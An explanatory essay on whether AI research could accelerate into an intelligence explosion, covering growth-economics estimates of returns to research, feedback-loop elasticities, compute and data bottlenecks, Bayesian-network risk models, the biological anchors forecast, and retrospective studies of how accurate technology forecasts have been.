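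Now suppose AI does all the research. If a software improvement halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. *L* is then some constant *k* times *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. One doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which can sustain *r* more doublings of quality. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

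This is the feedback equation dy/dt = y^a again, apart from a constant factor, with *a* equal to 1 + λ − β. Yudkowsky had no way to measure that exponent, but economists can estimate λ and β from records of past research. Those estimates remain valid only if the constants stay the same when AI does the research.

The step from *A* to *L* is easiest to defend for improvements that make AI cheaper to run. Other improvements make each AI more capable without changing the number of AIs. Chan and colleagues assume that these raise the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, but call the assumption potentially questionable. The assumption might be too cautious, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

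### Estimating *r* from past research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They used historical data on three subfields of AI research and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three suggest that progress would speed up after full automation. But the 90% ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

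Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, and calculate that after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. This assumes that AI already does all of the research, that *r* stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

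Other reasonable inputs give a slower result. Some estimates have software efficiency tripling each year, or doubling every 7.6 months. The tenfold speed-up then takes 29 months instead of 17. The separate values of λ and β also matter. Halving both leaves *r* unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ may be too high. It would mean that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's model, because researchers get in one another's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years. If bigger computers caused some of the progress, an estimate based only on the number of researchers will overstate their effect. Chan and colleagues point out that some inventions help much more at large scale, including the transformer, the design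 behind today's language models. They conclude that *r* would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

Some of the other likely errors go the opposite way. Most estimates of *r* cover only the first stage of training and leave out later training and better tools, which have also improved AI a great deal. Counting authors could make the estimate too high or too low, depending on how well the people who publish in a subfield represent everyone whose work contributes to it.

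### Adding up feedback loops

The condition on *r* applies only once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that also covers the present, when people and AI work together. They draw each quantity as a point in a diagram, with an arrow to every other quantity it directly affects. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input when other inputs stay the same.

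Cunningham and colleagues' basic model has two loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find better ones. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the two strengths are added together. If the total is above 1, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the speed of improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. They call this self-sustaining acceleration because it doesn't need more staff or computing hardware.

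In an invented example, the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 1.2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%. The core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, which brings the total to 0.8. Progress slows, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the core loop reaches 0.96 and the total 1.16. Each doubling then takes about 10% less time than the last. The total is the same exponent *a*, split into parts that researchers could measure separately.

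Simple addition no longer works when several quantities accumulate and each speeds up the others, as software and hardware might. Tom Davidson, who estimated when AGI will arrive, and three co-authors worked out the general condition for these cases in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition is easy to check for two quantities. If the software and hardware loops each have a strength of 0.7, each falls short of 1 by 0.3, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.09. If a 1% gain in either one speeds up improvement in the other by 0.4%, the product of those two links is 0.16. Because 0.16 is larger than 0.09, the two accelerate together, although each would have faded alone.

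More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Davidson and his co-authors include these economic loops. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their estimate for the present, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

Fast progress within the core loop might not reach people outside it, because the loop depends only on the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. These abilities could improve rapidly while others lag for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it mainly in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics.

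### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues apply their condition to AI companies by combining human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity of research effort. This abstraction could fail if the mix of the three changes. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results from many benchmarks into one score.

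They use estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while companies have also roughly tripled their staff and computing power. Efficiency has therefore grown as fast as research effort, so the return to research is 1. (This is the same ratio as *r*, though Ho and Whitfill counted only people.) The past relationship between computing power and the index implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort by itself to keep progress from slowing. That is about 15% per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

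The actual figure seems to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and note that it applies to human tasks, which are only part of research. The actual figure is therefore probably below 9%.

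But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would have added 19% each. By late 2026, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain. If the increase from fourfold to twelvefold took fewer than about seven points, the same rough method would put recent progress above the threshold, though the estimate would still rely on self-reports with the same weaknesses.

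The 9% figure doesn't contradict an *r* above 1, because *r* describes research after full automation, when a 1% rise in software quality would raise research effort by 1%. At 9% per point, the same rise currently raises it by only about 0.6%. So AI research could be below the threshold now and cross it as AI takes over more of the work.

Even the claim that research is now below the threshold depends on the return to research being close to 1. The table shows the same calculation with only that number changed.

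| Basis for the return to research | Return | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, inputs triple | 0.83 | 18% |
| Efficiency and inputs both triple | 1.0 | 15% |
| Lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 1.2 | 13% |
| Highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 1.9 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, inputs triple | 2.1 | 7% |

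In the last two rows, a gain of 9% would be enough. The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers all stages of training, whereas the threefold figure covers only the first. The tenfold figure is a doubtful match for inputs that only triple, since research inputs may now be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

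In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's nine co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same evidence that AI has not yet reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

### Experiments, data and tasks that people still do

A company could have millions of AI researchers and still lack the computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, with 10% going to final training runs. How much a shortage of computing power would slow research depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

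The CES formula that Hanson used to combine growth modes shows what is at stake. Let *L* be research labour and *E* the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1, and suppose they combine into

research effort = ((L^ρ + E^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how well one input replaces the other. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour increases and computing power stays the same.

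| How well labour replaces computing power | 10% more labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 1.05 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The three rows are almost identical for small changes in labour, but with a hundred times as much labour, the best case gives fifteen times as much research effort as the worst. In the bottom row, research effort can never quite double, however many AI researchers the company runs.

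Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used prices to try to determine which row is closest to the truth. If labour becomes more expensive relative to computing power and companies switch heavily to computing power, the two must be good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that the results depend on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't change this, because although they would let a company train the equivalent of a larger model on the same chips, the experiments would have to grow in the same proportion, so the chips couldn't run any more of them.

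Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this. Past inventions may also be a poor guide to what companies would invent with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If the number were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do.

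Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this limit by letting AI attempt problems and learn from whether each attempt succeeds. AI research suits this approach because an AI can often test a change to its own software quickly. Biology suits it less well because laboratory experiments are slow and expensive.

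Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose a company divides its computing power equally between two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed almost in half. Making it a million times as efficient barely reduces the total further, because the other process still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Its early stages might look exactly like self-sustaining acceleration, since the condition for it would hold until the unimproved process used most of the computing power.

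Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But their result depends on how quickly the remaining tasks become automatable, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain unautomated or how much they would slow progress.

### How long each round of improvement takes

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Equations like Jones's leave out this delay, so each tiny improvement immediately starts speeding up the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this omission changes the equations' predictions. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time.

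If improvement is continuous and follows the equation dA/dt = A², starting from *A* = 1, then *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit of time, and *A* increases by A² only at the end of each round, then *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows very fast but is finite after any number of rounds.

Ord proves that progress in rounds can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up without limit. Both conditions hold in Yudkowsky's version of Moore's law, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a round always takes at least some minimum time, for example a day, *A* will never become infinite, however large each improvement is.

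Even in continuous models, accelerating growth doesn't always reach infinity in finite time. If dA/dt is *A* multiplied by its own logarithm, growth keeps speeding up forever, but *A* remains finite at every date. Infinity looks almost inevitable in the economists' models once *a* exceeds 1, partly because they assume that the speed of improvement depends on a fixed power of *A*.

Ord finds it plausible that an acceleration would go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over research and each round of research became shorter. When the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster but constant exponential rate. Eventually it would slow as AI approached a limit, perhaps set by its hardware, training data or software design.

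This picture differs from that of Davidson and his colleagues, who derive conditions under which research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time. But Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects them to actually become infinite, so the practical disagreement is about when the equations stop being useful. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. That is possible if engineers can keep improving a trained model, but not if each doubling requires a new three-month training run. Ord also warns that growth can be dangerous without becoming infinite, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

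He also points out that Davidson and his co-authors measure *A* by how efficiently AI uses computing power. Their model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but each AI researcher is no cleverer than before. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. No model yet describes this self-improvement well, because researchers haven't agreed on a scale for intelligence.

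### The case for a single jump

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer a more sceptical model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples cheaply and quickly but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach them all. If the robot can reach 40% of the remaining apples, it soon picks nearly all of that 40%, and a second robot of the same height adds almost nothing. People then have to pick the other 60% at their usual pace, so the robot causes a one-time jump in progress but doesn't change the long-run rate.

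Jones's equation can't represent this because it describes all past research with one number. In that equation, two companies with equally efficient software have equally good prospects, even if one has used up all the easy improvements. The apple-picking model tracks the improvements that AI can reach separately from those it can't.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In just under two years, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two improvements from AI systems reduced the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a training method invented by people, reduced it by 21%. The comparison slightly favors the human method, because Muon came early in the contest, when training still took half an hour and there was much more time to save.

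METR made a more direct comparison in July 2026, using the same kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. Each 1% of extra speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labour, and the returns to that labour fell much more slowly. The curve for AI comes from a single run, and the task was a small part of AI research.

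AI research produces more capable AI, which would in turn find more improvements. Cunningham and Shetty therefore accept that repeated jumps could turn into self-sustaining acceleration if each generation found enough improvements to make the next generation's advance larger than its own. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current AI, which nobody can count in advance.

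AI researchers disagree about these limits too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder for AI. Staff at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Company staff have seen recent progress firsthand, but some interviewees noted that people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, so the 25 who agreed may not be typical.

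### Extending the new link beyond the evidence

Growth economists had estimated most of the links in these models before anyone applied them to self-improving AI. The new link is the effect of AI capability on research progress. Adding it to the existing equations lets forecasters model an intelligence explosion without a past example, but they need to know how strong the effect is now and how strong it will be when AI is far more capable.

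The equations have to cover a workforce far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate the future workforce at the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate per day by the about half a million that AI used, in one set of tests, on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.

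If the workforce grew a thousandfold, under Jones's equation research would immediately become almost 16,000 times as fast with λ at 1.40, or about 32 times as fast with λ at 0.5. Chan and colleagues don't make this calculation, and their 17-month estimate starts from today's pace. They warn that economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not hold for enormous amounts of labour, partly because some problems have to be solved in order.

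Ho and Whitfill argue in an article for Epoch AI that the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest several that AI companies could run. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power to measure how well one replaces the other. This would cost less with AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. A randomised trial could also compare researchers using a new model with researchers using the previous one, replacing the self-reports behind the 9% figure. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because outsiders need those figures to estimate *r*.

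These measurements would show how strong the arrow is over the range that companies have tested. Ord argues that they could not confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. A total elasticity above 1 today is some evidence that progress will keep speeding up, but the elasticity could fall next year if AI runs out of easy improvements. A total below 1 is weak reassurance because it could later rise, especially if it has been rising with each new model.

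## Combining analogies and causes in one model

Nobody has yet measured how much harder AI will be to improve once it is far more capable than today's systems. Forecasters do have indirect evidence, such as how quickly human intelligence evolved, and some use analogies like this as evidence in causal models. They write each disputed claim in a box, or node, draw arrows to the claims it affects, and attach probabilities, so that changing one belief updates every belief that depends on it. Statisticians call this kind of diagram a Bayesian network.

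### From the brain to an intelligence explosion

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large model of this kind. It began as Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, which the MTAIR team extended after reviewing the literature and consulting experts. The full model runs from ways of building advanced AI to ways people might lose control of it. One of its starting points is the module "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence".

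The module concerns high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It draws on five sources of analogy and on general beliefs about matters such as whether intelligence is a single thing. For each source, the table gives one claim that would suggest such an AI is easy to improve further, and a reason for doubt.

| Source | Claim suggesting that improvement is easy | Reason for doubt |
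|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose faster and faster up to modern humans | Language came late in evolution but early in AI, so the difficulties may differ |
| Human brain | The cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses one simple algorithm throughout | Regions with particular functions are in the same places in everyone |
| Human culture | The scientific method suddenly gave people much more control over nature | AI may absorb such gains before it reaches the human level |
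| Machine learning | Progress comes from a few breakthroughs | Citations may be no more concentrated on a few papers than in other fields |
| History of AI | Simple methods with more computing power keep beating elaborate ones | The computing power has to keep growing |

Evidence on whether the cortex uses one algorithm includes experiments in which researchers connected ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part then began to process some visual information. But even someone who was certain that the cortex uses one algorithm might not know what this implies about AI. The MTAIR team therefore separated the probability that a claim is true from its relevance, meaning how much more likely the claim would be in a world where AI is easy to improve than in one where AI is hard to improve.

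Suppose a forecaster starts out undecided between an easy world and a hard one. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The forecaster thinks a uniform cortex has a 60% probability in an easy world and 40% in a hard one. Learning for certain that the cortex is uniform would then raise the probability of an easy world from 50% to 60%, and learning that it isn't would lower it to 40%. If the forecaster is 80% sure that the cortex is uniform, the result is

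0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

The module turns its inputs into four general beliefs about how hard it is to improve AI at around the human level, whether this quickly becomes much harder beyond that level, whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above ours, and whether progress has to wait for something other than intelligence, such as experiments. For instance, software copies of brains that ran a million times as fast as ours would have to wait for computers that seemed a million times slower to them.

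These beliefs change the probabilities of other nodes in the model. If improvement is hard around the human level, AI is unlikely to reach that level in a sudden jump, so the node for a discontinuity gets a lower probability. An intelligence explosion becomes less likely if improvement quickly gets much harder beyond that level, if the upper limit is close, or if progress has to wait for experiments.

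To continue the example, suppose a discontinuity has a 30% chance in an easy world and a 5% chance in a hard one. With a 56% probability of an easy world, the overall chance of a discontinuity is 19%. Complete certainty that the cortex is uniform would raise it only to 20%, because most of the doubt is about what the cortex implies about AI.

Combining several analogies can also count the same evidence more than once. MTAIR uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each claim as independent evidence. Suppose an easy world starts at even odds, all five claims in the table are true, and each is one and a half times as likely in an easy world. The odds of an easy world would then be 1.5⁵ to 1, a probability of about 88%. But the sources overlap. The evolution of human intelligence is largely the evolution of the human brain, and machine learning is the recent part of the history of AI. If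 all five claims followed from a single fact, they should count only once, and the probability would be 60%.

### Using the brain to estimate a date

An analogy can also supply a quantity. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI". Several of her estimates, which she called biological anchors, started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest counted all the calculations animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra gave each estimate a weight, then projected when developers could afford that much computation, given rising spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

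Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that this repeated the mistake behind Moravec's failed forecast. In his view, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn to build minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given what they have learned. Only the first follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the others can ruin the forecast. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't use it to predict a date without knowing today's minimum.

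Yudkowsky also denied that we can infer from the brain how much computation a mind requires. Because neurons are so much slower than computer chips, the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by simulating each in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. He was confident that people who understood intelligence could build a mind that used less computation than a brain.

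Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build AI in this expensive way, not assumed that they would. They argued that a cheaper method would only bring the date forward, which makes her forecast a rough upper limit on how long AI will take. But the limit holds only if the anchors are high enough, and developers who understood intelligence poorly might need far more computation than a brain uses. Yudkowsky thought the biological estimates were very weak evidence about the date either way. He also thought, for other reasons, that Cotra's dates were too late.

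Most forecasters now expect AGI well before 2052, the date Cotra forecast with her Bio Anchors model, though nobody has built it yet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to explain what went wrong. Cotra expected effective computing power, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed.

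Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year, but she assumed a lower rate because progress on narrow tests might overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy tasks like the one in that study.

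As a simplified calculation, suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, which is roughly the gap Astral Codex Ten describes. If effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, this takes about 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms cuts it to 13 years, and using the actual growth rate cuts it to 12. If the brain were a misleading guide and AGI needed ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the 22-year forecast would lengthen by less than two years. The biological estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 50,000 to change the forecast as much as the mistake about algorithms did.

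So the analogy that drew most of the criticism mattered less than an ordinary trend. Yudkowsky had said that progress in algorithms was hard to quantify, and that is where the forecast failed. But he had also said that not knowing one factor would invalidate the whole prediction, and the model did better than he expected. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, it predicted AGI in about 2030. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, although they could be wrong too.

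### Multiplying the steps of an argument

A forecaster who passes probabilities from one claim to the next can easily get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose an intelligence explosion requires five things to be true, and each has an 80% chance. The chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 80%. If no two can be false at once, the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%, so one of them is always false and an explosion is impossible.

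The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true. For example, someone who learns that AI can design useful experiments should become more confident that it can interpret the results. If the probabilities estimated this way for the five steps are 80%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the probability that all five are true is their product, 58%.

Even a correct product gives the chance of only one route to the outcome. Better software might not be enough to cause an explosion by itself, but software and hardware might accelerate together, or revenue from AI might pay for enough new chips. If the software route has a 33% chance, and two other independent routes have chances of 20% and 15%, the chance that at least one succeeds is

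1 − 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 54%.

A sceptic who lists only the software route would underestimate the chance by 21 percentage points. An enthusiast can overestimate it by counting three versions of the same route as if they were independent.

Yudkowsky argued for earlier dates than Cotra's because he expected that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, someone would probably find better methods first. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such replacement has appeared, but that existing methods have advanced fast enough to make his dates look more plausible than hers.

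A model that includes every known route can still have the wrong structure, so its answer also needs the correction for flawed arguments.

### Finding the question that matters most

These models are more useful for finding which uncertainties matter than for producing a final probability. A forecaster can change one input at a time and see how much the answer changes. This works only if the inputs vary over a wide enough range. Cotra let readers adjust her numbers, but her report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for crucial rates, including algorithmic progress.

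People who disagree can also ask each other what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of doing this for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with strong records of short-term prediction. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change the estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used the results to shortlist questions for more careful forecasts.

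They ranked the questions by how much the answer would change a forecaster's mind on average. Suppose you estimate a risk at 10%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and would move your estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Another has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, but would move your estimate to 90% if it did. By the researchers' measure, learning whether the first event happens would remove about 4.5% of your uncertainty on average, and learning whether the second happens would remove only about 0.5%.

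Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions on forecasting websites, but they removed an average of only about 1.2% of the uncertainty. The best one, which asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from doing things such as voting or using their money, removed 3.6%. This was mostly because of one person who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened. Without that person, the figure would have been about 0.5%.

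The procedure did show where the groups differed. The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. For the experts, the most informative question was whether, by 2070, anyone would have built a highly capable AI that passed tests of whether it does what people want. They expected the answer to remove about 15% of their uncertainty, while the superforecasters expected it to remove only 0.4% of theirs. These figures are rough, because at most eight people answered each question.

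Even the best question may not bring people much closer to agreement. In an earlier project at the same institute, worried experts and sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Hanson and Yudkowsky could use the same procedure on self-improving AI, but they might also find that their main disagreement is about events too far off to check soon.

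### Whether the combination adds evidence

People often hold inconsistent beliefs. Some forecasters McCaslin and colleagues surveyed initially gave probabilities that couldn't all be true. For example, if an event has a 20% chance of happening and extinction has a 10% chance if it does, the total risk of extinction must be at least 2%, not 1%. A diagram makes such mistakes easier to notice.

Working through the details can also change the overall estimate. Seven superforecasters later estimated the risk of extinction under all sixteen combinations of four events, and their average came to 0.94%. Two had raised their estimates about fourfold since the main survey, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the exercise caused the increases or the two were responding to AI news in the intervening months. If the exercise was the cause, the two raised their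 estimates because they had worked out what their other beliefs implied, without learning anything new about AI.

A model can lead to new evidence by showing what to measure. A wider range for algorithmic progress in Cotra's model would have shown that it deserved more research, and researchers could have collected more data on it. The relevance of an analogy is much harder to measure. Nobody can examine a sample of worlds to see whether uniform brains are more common where AI is easy to improve, so each forecaster has to judge how much more likely they are in such worlds. If all five claims in MTAIR's table are true, a forecaster who thinks each is 1.1 times as likely in a world where AI is easy to improve gets a 62% chance that ours is such a world, while one who thinks each is three times as likely gets more than 99%.

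## How forecasts made by each method have turned out

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. The list included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers, but also human hibernation lasting months or years and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright (2002) checked the list, and other researchers have since scored larger collections of old forecasts and sorted them by method. The record for self-improving AI is much thinner, consisting mainly of side predictions from the 2008 debate and a few recent forecasts whose target dates have begun to arrive.

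### Scoring old forecasts by method

Albright asked eight experts to independently rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecast innovations on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications, and less than about 50% for every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing and communications technologies were already steadily improving and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

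Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed Albright's study for Open Philanthropy, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of their hundred forecasts. They rated some innovations on a separate "less likely" list as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the hundred were even more likely. But Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other informed people in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was a good score for the time.

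The Tauri Group, an American consultancy, collected forecasts from many sources for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of these forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. However, expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

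The consultancy repeated the work in 2012 with a larger sample. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the consultancy's researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did better than a theoretical random guess. But the researchers could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, so knowing the method behind a single forecast doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe it.

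Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same team to study forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and checked 435 of them. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. A forecast succeeded if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The table leaves out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each.

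| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Differences in success rate between the methods may be due as much to the documents the forecasts came from as to the methods themselves. Forecasts that extended a trend succeeded more often than those based on models, and much more often than those made by experts. But half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report on space. Without that report, quantitative trends succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as models. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single study published in 1964.

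Forecasters also used the methods for different questions. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 18% successful. They made up about a third of the forecasts from models and from scenarios, but only about a ninth of those from quantitative trends. Analogy isn't one of the categories, so Green and Armstrong's experiment on conflicts remains better evidence about that method.

In this study, success rates did not clearly differ by time span. They were 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the 30% rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as a success, so similar success rates don't mean that forecasters can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

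Using trends doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu rates the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as 3% accurate and lists exponential progress among the ideas Kaku relied on. John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers, made predictions too vague for Luu to give a percentage, but he probably did better than most of the other futurists on the big picture.

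### Why the scores differ so much

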